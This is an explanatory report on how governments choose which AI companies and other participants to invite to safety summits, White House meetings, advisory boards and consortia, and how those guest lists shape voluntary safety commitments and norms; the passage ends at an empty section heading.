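# Who Is Invited When Governments Convene AI Companies, and How That Shapes Safety Norms

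## What are these meetings, and what do they produce?

Since 2023 governments have repeatedly called AI companies to summits, White House meetings and drafting groups, which have usually produced a promise about safety. A *convening* is a meeting, or a series of meetings, that a government calls and companies attend to discuss or agree how the companies should behave. The *guest list* covers which people and organisations the government invites, and which of them get into the smaller rooms where a few people settle the wording.

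On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump hosted a lunch on AI at the White House. Six companies signed a one-page accord that day, promising internal safety controls and outside audits. They were Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch, but Microsoft did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). IBM had attended the UK's AI summit in 2023 and signed safety pledges at Seoul in 2024, but *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), published that morning, does not include it. IBM was apparently not invited, though the list shows only acceptances, so it may have declined.

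Of these three companies, only Meta is a *signatory*, meaning a company or state that has formally put its name to a commitment. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Those deadlines do not apply to Microsoft or IBM.

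So the invitation seems to matter. It is harder to tell who draws up the list, whether a different list would have led to a different text, which firms end up with obligations, and whether the result hinders new companies, partly because governments do not pick their guests at random. Before the lunch, Isenstadt and Curi reported that the administration already wanted a hands-off approach that relied on the industry's expertise. A government with that aim would probably invite executives and be content with a light accord, so the light accord is weak evidence that the executives influenced it.

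### Four kinds of convening

A host government invites other governments to an **international summit**, usually along with companies, academics and civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as unions, rights groups and consumer groups). The UK held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, wanted only about 100 people, partly because the venue was small, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries besides the host: 40 from industry, 46 from academia and civil society, 27 governments and 7 international bodies.

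Attending a summit does not necessarily mean helping to draft what it produces. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, ministers were due to meet companies, academics and civil society on the second day. The companies' safety pledges came out on the first day, as the talks were getting under way, so the wording was settled before most of the guests had spoken. Later summits in Paris and New Delhi had other priorities. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that the US vice president had used the Paris meeting to try to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

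A **closed meeting of executives with a head of government** is smaller and more private. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Joe Biden dropped by. The White House (2023) published the names. Meta, whose chief executive would circulate the draft of the 2026 accord, was not there. No one from a university or a rights group was there either, although the White House described the meeting as part of a wider effort to engage with researchers, civil rights organisations and others. Some of these meetings are not about safety. The discussion at a White House dinner in September 2025 was about American leadership in innovation, according to the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025), and a roundtable in March 2026 dealt with electricity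 bills.

A **standing advisory board** has members and is meant to keep meeting. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced a board of 22 people to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as pipelines and power grids. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), they were technology and infrastructure executives, civil rights leaders, academics and policymakers. That is a broader mix than at either of the White House meetings just described, but the board's job was to make recommendations, which are easy to ignore.

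In a **drafting group**, the guests help write the text over weeks or months. The European Union used one, with about a thousand participants at the start, for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. Drafting is a formal part of the group's work, whereas for other meetings executives may draft a text privately beforehand, as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did when he circulated a draft of the accord before the September lunch.

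### Four kinds of product

States sign **declarations**. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 governments set out a shared view of the risks from the most advanced AI and promised to work together on the evidence, the British minister Scully (2023) told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*. The declaration placed no obligations on companies.

Companies make **pledges**. In July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the White House commitments on safety, security and trust, including one to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (American National Standards Institute, 2023) lists the commitments. Pledges vary a great deal in how easily anyone could check them. A pledge to hire an external auditor by 31 December is checkable,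 but the September accord's promise of "robust internal controls" mostly is not, at least until someone defines "robust".

A **testing agreement** is narrower. The company lets a government body or another outside evaluator examine its models, preferably before release. At Bletchley, companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models, and some promised to work with a new British institute on testing before deployment. Scully mentioned no consequence for a model that did badly.

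The European code is the main example of a **code with legal effect**. Signing it is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show this some other way, whereas refusing to sign at the White House left a company's obligations unchanged.

### Norms, promises and laws

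A *safety norm* is a shared expectation of how AI developers should limit harm, whether or not a law backs it. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Governments collect these commitments in the hope of creating norms, which also apply to companies that promised nothing. For example, testing for dangerous capabilities is a norm if customers and rivals expect it even from a developer that has never signed anything, and think worse of that developer if it doesn't test. If only the signatories feel pressure to test, the commitments have not yet created a norm.

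Law differs from both because it covers every firm that meets its terms and because somebody can enforce it. The 2026 accord came with no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the outcome as the United States sticking to self-regulation. The December meeting added deadlines, but the pledges remained voluntary. The companies must hire their auditors by a certain date, but Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

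Voluntary pledges can still become law, however. The accord's signatories allowed that it might later make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". On the opening day of the Seoul summit, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' pledges but added that regulation would have to accompany them, while Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that they helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Both comments are in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). If they are right, those invited to settle a pledge may also be shaping a later law that would bind firms that were not invited. This is a large part of why it matters who is invited, even when the resulting document is non-binding.

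### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The safety pledges are mostly aimed at *frontier models*, general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Bletchley Declaration describes them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold rises whenever somebody releases a more capable model, which makes it awkward to write into a rule.

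Regulators have therefore often preferred to count computing power. Belfield (2024) explained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, while a company can report the amount of computation in advance. By 2024, the threshold that had emerged was 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a fifth of the threshold and 10,000 times as many as GPT-2.

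Drawing the line this way affects who gets invited. Belfield expected training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any academic group, open-source group or start-up could afford, and concluded that governance of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That is probably the best reason a host could give for keeping the list short. It assumes, as he acknowledged, that progress will keep coming mainly from more computing power. Better algorithms, or ways of spreading a training run over many sites, would weaken the case and might produce a frontier developer that no host had thought to invite.

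A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish one if they had not already. Each company was to describe how it measures the risks of its frontier models, identify the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that point. If no safeguard could keep the risk low enough, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate, so the level of risk that triggers this promise could differ from one company to another.

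Still, the practice had spread quickly. Before Bletchley, the British government had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and Scully listed seven that did, the same seven that had made pledges to the White House that July. Six months after Bletchley, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had promised to do something similar in more detail. This is one of the clearer cases of a norm starting to form, although the number of promises doesn't show how firmly it took hold.

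### AI safety institutes

When these meetings began, most governments had nobody who could test a frontier model, so several set up an *AI safety institute* to do this testing. The UK and the US announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. In 2025 the UK institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

AI safety institutes are technical bodies inside government. They mainly evaluate AI systems, running them through sets of tasks to find out, for example, how much a model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also do research, help develop standards and work with counterparts abroad. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) report in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the British institute had about £100 million in funding and dozens of researchers,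 while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory power, as Araujo and colleagues stressed. (The EU's AI Office, which does some of the same work, is also a regulator.) An institute without such powers cannot demand a model or stop a release, so what it can test depends heavily on what companies have agreed to. That is one reason governments keep calling companies to meetings. Some critics worry that the institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, is close enough to affect their impartiality.

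### The main convenings, May 2023 to December 2026

Hosts do not all count their guests in the same way, so the figures below are a mixture of people, companies and organisations.

| Date | Host | Guests | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | White House | 4 chief executives, 10 officials | Promise to continue talks |
| 21 July 2023 | White House | 7 companies | Pledges on safety, security and trust |
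| 1–2 November 2023 | UK (Bletchley Park) | 120 governments and organisations besides the host | Declaration by 28 governments; testing plan |
| 26 April 2024 | US Department of Homeland Security | 22 members | Standing advisory board |
| 21–22 May 2024 | UK and South Korea (Seoul) | 16 signatory companies, with governments and others | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| September 2024 to July 2025 | European Commission | About 1,000 participants at the start | Code of practice for general-purpose AI |
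| February 2025 | France (Paris) | Governments, companies and others | Declaration by states |
| 4 September 2025 | White House | Business and technology leaders | Discussion of American leadership in AI |
| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | Heads of state, ministers and business leaders | Declaration by states |
| 4 March 2026 | White House | Technology companies | Ratepayer Protection Pledge, on electricity costs |
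| 29 September 2026 | White House | 31 confirmed guests | Accord with 6 company signatories |
| December 2026 | White House AI task force | 6 companies | Deadlines for carrying out the accord |

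## Who chooses the guests, and under what rules?

The United States is useful for comparing ways of choosing guests because officials there used four methods with much the same companies between May 2023 and April 2024. The White House and a group of senators each drew up a guest list. A cabinet secretary chose the members of an advisory board himself, and a standards agency advertised for members and took applications.

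### The White House meetings of 2023

The White House settled the guest list for its 4 May 2023 meeting at least two days ahead, since a reporter had a copy of the invitation by then, according to Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023). It described the guests as the chief executives of four American companies "at the forefront of AI innovation". Meta seems to fit that description too, but an official explained its absence by saying that the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side", as Fortune (2023) reported, citing CNN.

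The key part of the official's criterion is the reference to consumer products. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all had public chatbots, while Meta's best models were available mainly to researchers. But Anthropic sold its model mostly to businesses, so the criterion doesn't fully explain the list. Some AI ethics specialists complained that the White House had left out the people who had been warning about the technology for years, according to Tech Newsday's *Biden's meeting with AI firms displeases ethics experts* (2023).

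Eleven weeks later, Meta was one of the seven companies that signed the July pledges. On 12 September, eight more companies signed essentially the same text: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The administration does not appear to have published how it picked either group, but the names rule out some criteria. Companies did not have to be large, since Inflection, which signed in July, was a start-up little more than a year old. By September, they did not have to be capable of training frontier models either, since Palantir and Salesforce were known for business software. The White House had also stopped requiring companies to be American, since Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British. Perhaps officials began with the best-known developers and then included any relevant company that would accept the text. It is hard to be sure because the lists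 would not include companies that declined an invitation.

### Senator Schumer's forums

Congress was choosing guests at the same time. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a series of AI Insight Forums, which he ran with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. He promised a kickoff with "most of the leaders in the AI industry and some of the skeptics", according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*. The guests who attended fit that description fairly well.

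FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* reported that more than 65 senators came to the first forum on 13 September. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The press and public could not attend. Advocacy groups objected to the closed session and to the number of executives, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer beforehand asking for a voice. He had invited the film studios' association and the screenwriters' union, but no artist who worked with the technology, Axios reported. Schumer replied that he had "a balanced and diverse group at the table".

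He had some grounds for saying so. The president of the main American union federation attended, and so did Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, as the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed out. Some senators were unhappy that the format did not let them speak or ask questions.

The later forums drew on a wider range of people. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists the participants in the eighth forum, which was on AI's risks. They included Yoshua Bengio, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on the danger of losing control of AI), a venture capitalist from Andreessen Horowitz, the director of the research group Data & Society, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The four senators, writing as the Senate AI Working Group,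 later said they had tried to include start-ups and established companies, hardware and software suppliers, academics, unions and civil rights leaders at each forum. More than 150 experts took part across all the forums.

The senators drew on the forums for a policy roadmap, which they published in May 2024 with a list of attendees and links to their written statements. The public can read those statements but not what the guests said in the room. The guests didn't have to sign anything, which probably made it easier to invite people who disagreed with each other.

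### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, the main federal law on outside advice, could not have forced Schumer to open his meetings to the public, because it covers groups that advise the president or executive agencies, not Congress. Within the executive branch, it applies broadly. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that a group can be covered whether officials call it a task force, panel, board, council or working group. These groups usually bring together experts and affected parties to exchange ideas and make recommendations to the government.

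If a group falls under the Act, the agency responsible has to do the following, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015):

1. It files a charter before the committee starts work. The charter gives the committee's objectives and duties, the likely cost and number of meetings, and the date when the committee should end.
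2. It appoints members who are "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".
3. It announces meetings in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and holds them in public unless a specific exception applies.
4. It lets the public inspect the committee's papers and minutes, apart from material that freedom-of-information law protects.

Members of the public may file written statements and, if the agency's guidelines allow, address the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee worked this way. In November 2023, the government gave notice that the committee would hold an open web conference on 13 December to deliberate on draft recommendations, according to Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology November 2023* (2023).

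A meeting with chief executives can avoid these requirements because the Act covers advice from a group *as a group*. The current regulations in the eCFR (the government's online edition) exclude gatherings where each person gives an official individual advice, and gatherings to exchange facts or information. Guests can still give individual advice on behalf of their companies, provided that the agency does not manage or control those companies, according to guidance that FindLaw reproduces.

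Four chief executives can each tell the vice president what their company thinks, and this legally counts as four separate pieces of advice. If she asked them to agree on a joint recommendation, they would start to look like a committee. The July 2023 pledges were probably even further from being covered by the Act, because a company that promises to test its own models is not giving the government advice.

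There is a limit, at least on paper. An older version of the rules, also on FindLaw, exempted meetings requested by an outside group, provided that the president did not use the group "recurrently as a preferred source of advice or recommendations". A White House that repeatedly sought collective advice from the same few executives would therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that hosted a single lunch. But someone would have to sue, and whether the Act itself gives private parties the right to do so is an open question, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. The guide also notes that the definition of an advisory committee has often been litigated. Most challengers have relied on a different statute.

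Oddly, the White House can work out an industry's promises with that industry in private, while a committee that can only make recommendations has to deliberate in public.

### The Homeland Security board

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board of 2024 was exempt from the Act, although it looks like the sort of body the Act was written for. It had named members with two-year terms, and its job was to give advice. The Homeland Security Act allows the secretary of homeland security to exempt advisory bodies, and Alejandro Mayorkas exempted this one because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter", according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024).

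President Biden had ordered the board's creation the previous October, requiring only that it include AI experts from the private sector, academia and government. Mayorkas decided the rest and could appoint up to 35 members, who served at his pleasure. The department described its notice about the board as "not a solicitation for membership". It promised a balanced membership, chosen without regard to political affiliation, but the exemption meant that outsiders could not hold it to the Act's balance requirement. Mayorkas told reporters that he was personally involved in choosing the members, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*.

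He chose 22 people. Going by the list SecurityInfoWatch printed, 13 ran companies, 3 were public officials (a governor, a mayor and the president's science adviser) and 6 came from civil rights groups, think tanks, universities and other nonprofits. Ten of the 13 companies were technology firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The other three were Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman.

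The membership is a strange mix for a board on critical infrastructure. Mayorkas said its advice would cover 16 sectors, including financial services and food and agriculture, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. Yet he appointed nobody from a bank, a food company, a hospital or an electricity utility. He seems to have picked mainly people who make AI rather than people who would have to run a power grid with it.

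SecurityWeek noted that Meta and X were missing too. Asked why there were no social media companies, Mayorkas called social media "a discrete line of endeavor" that he did not feel was central to the board's work. FedScoop added that social media was not technically one of the 16 sectors. This is a fine reason for leaving out a social network but a weak one for leaving out Meta, which was also one of the leading developers of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An infrastructure operator could install such a model on its own machines without dealing with Meta, which seems like something the board would want to discuss. Google's parent company, which owns YouTube, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, both got seats. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* covered the complaint that open-source developers had no voice on the board.

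The members first met in May 2024. Mayorkas said afterward that civil rights and civil liberties were "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. The civil rights leaders may have persuaded him, but he had picked them and may well have thought so already. That November the department published a voluntary framework, drawn up with the board, on how cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others should divide the work of keeping AI safe.

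The board lost its members on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, when the acting secretary ended every membership of every advisory committee in the department. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*. Senator Gary Peters protested in a letter, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), that named the AI board among the affected bodies. The board existed without members until 7 March, when the department abolished it and seven other bodies. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites the Federal Advisory Committee Act as part of its authority. This is confusing because the board was exempt from that act, but the notice covered all eight bodies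 together and does not undo the exemption.

### The NIST consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the American AI safety institute, instead placed an open call in the Federal Register in November 2023 for members of a consortium to work on ways of measuring and testing AI. Any organisation could apply if it had expertise, products, data or models to contribute. NIST would take complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, and each member would sign a research agreement, according to its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023).

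More than 600 organisations had sent NIST letters of interest in joining its AI safety consortium by 15 January 2024, when it stopped accepting them, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). NIST admitted about 200 at first. They included large technology companies, start-ups, universities, nonprofits and state and local governments, according to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. The open call therefore initially left out about two-thirds of applicants. Some presumably applied too late or sent incomplete letters, but NIST also judged whether applicants could contribute something useful. Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, noted that the Future of Life Institute, a well-known nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, was not a member.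 It is unclear whether it had applied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, according to Fortune (2025).

In August 2024 the safety institute also made separate agreements with just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to their new models before and after release, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST. Consortium membership included none of this. The short list made sense because only a few companies had frontier models to test. It also meant that the open call governed the discussion of methods, while private agreements governed the testing of the models that people were most worried about. The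 pattern has continued with the Trump administration's 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models, which is available only to participating companies, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

Unlike the Homeland Security board, the consortium survived the change of president. It grew to about 280 members, but NIST has not published records of its meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. On 29 May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name, shifted the focus towards innovation and adoption, and asked for new members. Some of the old work continues, including a restarted group on chemical and biological security, according to NIST. Existing members did not have to reapply, though NIST (2026) warned that they might have to sign amendments reflecting the new direction.

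In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". But under those amendments, members may describe the consortium in public only in a set paragraph that NIST supplies, and must send NIST any op-ed for clearance, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August 2026. Any organisation can still apply, but individuals cannot join, and NIST screens every applicant. A campaigning group might reasonably decide not to join because of these restrictions.

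### What each criterion leaves out

The lists overlap a great deal, as the table shows for seven companies or groups of companies.

| Company | White House meeting, May 2023 | White House pledges, 2023 | Insight Forums | Homeland Security board | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
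| Microsoft | Yes | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | July | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | September | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk's companies | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Hosts invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft whichever selection method they used. Meta was building much the same kind of model throughout, but whether it was invited depended on how the host described the field. This suggests that the choice of criterion matters most for companies just outside the most obvious candidates, and for everyone who is not a developer.

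**Model capability** is the easiest criterion to defend when the subject is frontier models, since only those who have such models can usefully promise to test them. But it leaves out the people who use the models or are affected by them, as well as independent researchers, who may know more about a model's failures than the developer's chief executive does. It can also miss a developer whose best work is not yet public. Officials also need a way to judge capability, and in May 2023 they seem to have relied partly on how well known each company's products were.

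No host gave size as a reason for inviting a company, and a strict test of size would have excluded Inflection and probably Anthropic. Size may still affect who takes part. The NIST consortium was technically open to large and small companies, but a large company has lawyers to negotiate a research agreement and staff to send to working groups, whereas a start-up with ten engineers may miss the deadline.

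Choosing members for their role in infrastructure should favour the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids. On the Homeland Security board, this criterion helped them little, and its clearest effect was to justify leaving out social media companies. It suits general-purpose AI poorly because the technology is used across sectors, so a developer can matter a great deal to infrastructure while earning its money from something else.

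**Political access** is harder to assess because officials don't offer it as a reason. Every member of the Homeland Security board lost their seat, including those whose companies were soon back at the White House for other meetings. This shows that a seat can depend on who holds office, but not that anyone got one through friendship or lost one through a quarrel. The September 2026 lunch, which had a smaller and more personal guest list, is a better place to look for evidence of access. If access does matter, it probably disadvantages critics of the government of the day and companies without Washington lobbyists.

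Choosing guests by their **willingness to sign** leaves out objectors, including any who think a pledge is too weak. It also makes the published record misleading, because fifteen signatures out of fifteen look like agreement across the industry even if the White House approached twenty companies. A host that wants a full set of signatures can leave a likely refuser off the guest list or soften the text until that company will sign. Outsiders can't tell from the list of signatories alone whether the host did either.

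## How does a guest list change what is agreed?

A guest list can weaken an agreement if negotiators soften a pledge until the most reluctant company will sign. Guests can also shape the agreement by deciding what the meeting discusses, writing the first draft, or being the only people in the room who know how the technology works. Prestige can strengthen the agreement, since a company that wants to be on the list may accept more than it would have offered. These effects often occur together, but each should leave somewhat different evidence.

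### Setting the agenda

People at a meeting can't agree on a subject that nobody raises. Executives of companies that build frontier models will naturally talk about how to test them. They have less reason to bring up police surveillance or the pay of people who label training data, so those subjects can go undiscussed even if nobody vetoes them.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 of 17 interviews, more than any other. One AI ethics researcher complained that developers focus attention on text and image generation, and as a result uses in law enforcement and the military are ignored. A think-tank executive thought the most important stage might be before anyone drafts a law, because the framing at that stage largely determines the draft.

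Evidence for this route would show officials turning to a new subject after the guests spoke to them, and the Bletchley summit partly fits. In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that put growth ahead of emerging risks and called it premature to regulate the models behind chatbots. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that in May the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed the risk of human extinction and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June.

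However, many other people were trying to get his attention that spring. An open letter in March had called for a pause in training the largest models, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. A House of Lords committee had suggested a global summit as early as 2018, though on the ethical use of AI. The three executives may have influenced the summit's subject more than the decision to hold one.

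### Supplying the first draft

Whoever writes the first draft makes dozens of small choices that others would have to spend time reversing. At a one-day meeting they have little time, so they will probably object to the worst sentences and leave the rest. Comparing drafts can test this, because if a company's distinctive wording survives into the final text, its draft mattered. Hosts rarely publish drafts, so the reports that Meta's chief executive circulated one before the 2026 accord are especially useful.

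An old agreement can also shape the starting point for a new one. In October 2023 the British government set out nine safety processes for frontier developers. In *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), it acknowledged taking six of them from the pledges that companies had made to the White House in July. The other three dealt with managing risk as models become more capable, monitoring misuse and controlling training data. So the White House's choice of guests, all of them American companies, affected the starting point for a British summit.

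### Supplying the technical information

Officials who cannot test a model themselves have to ask the developer about it. The UK Government wrote of a "large information asymmetry" between the people who develop frontier systems and those who oversee or use them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the matter.

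A company can take advantage of this without lying. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies publicised responsible uses of AI while withholding details of their training data. A former congressional staffer said that debating technical details with a company was like debating strategy with the military, which knows far more about its own statistics and can always produce more.

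Good evidence for this route would be a case in which officials adopted a claim that only the company could check, then changed their minds when somebody else checked it. Less direct evidence comes from processes in which anybody can contribute. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 American government notices about AI and extracted the sources each cited. For comments of a given length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

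This suggests that a closed meeting of executives misses a good deal of evidence that other people would have supplied. But it does not show that officials can do without the companies. Cited work is usually already public, while often only the developer of an unreleased model knows what officials most need to know about it.

Inviting academics should help, but some depend on the same companies for money and computing power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies directly influence the evidence base through these ties. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a small circle of researchers at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large percentage had.

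### Needing everyone's consent

A voluntary commitment applies only to companies that agree to it, so any company whose signature the host wants can hold out for a weaker text. In an illustration with invented numbers, five companies will accept a strictness of at most 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and they hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the market respectively. The agreed standard is the lowest of the signatories' maximums. The host adds companies one at a time, starting with the most willing.

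| Signatories | Agreed strictness | Market share covered (%) | Strictness × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 30 | 270 |
| 2 | 7 | 55 | 385 |
| 3 | 6 | 75 | 450 |
| 4 | 4 | 90 | 360 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

An agreement with three signatories does best. Adding the fourth company brings in 15 per cent of the market at a strictness of 4, a gain of 60, but lowers strictness by 2 for the 75 per cent already covered, a loss of 150.

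Multiplying the two numbers makes sense if harm adds up across users, as it might with biased or misleading answers. It makes less sense for the risk that somebody will use a model to make a biological weapon, because that person needs only one model and will look for the least careful developer. Suppose harm depends entirely on that developer, and companies outside the agreement operate at a strictness of 1. Signing up all five companies then gives a result of 2, while any smaller group leaves at least one company outside and gives 1. The widest list therefore gives the best result, even though its standard is low.

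A host could try to get both benefits by writing two texts, a minimum of 2 for everyone and a stricter standard of 6 for the three willing companies. This scores 500 by the first measure, better than any single text, and still scores 2 by the second. But the companies' limits are not really fixed, because a company may accept 6 only if its rivals do too. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety framework, notes that the framework had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

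In a 1996 article on the same problem in treaties, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. In the example above, a company that already operates at 7 and signs a standard of 6 has made an agreement that is quite strict but not deep, because the company doesn't have to change anything.

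In a later article, they argued that states that want deep cooperation can reach a deeper agreement by starting as a small group and admitting others over time than by inviting everyone at the start. In the example, the first three companies would settle on 6 and the others could join later on those terms. This is a good argument for a short guest list if the outsiders eventually want to join, but it is much weaker if a single careless outsider could do enormous damage in the meantime.

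Requiring consent also has an advantage. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can skip safety precautions to go faster, at some risk of a disaster that wipes out their gains. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the paper's formulas imply that when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, careless development wins out even though careful development would be better collectively. Below that range, moving fast is better for society in the model, so punishing everyone who takes risks would do harm.

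A regulator usually doesn't know which case it is in. Han and colleagues therefore let developers commit to safety in pairs. The commitment stands only if both agree, and only developers who break it are punished. This worked well in all the short races they modelled. But it relies on punishment, which the White House accord lacks, and a host can't use results about agreements between two developers to decide how many to invite.

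The best evidence that the need for consent weakened a real text would be a clause that became softer after a particular company objected. Loose phrases such as "as appropriate" are only a hint, because officials may write them without any company objecting.

### The prestige of membership

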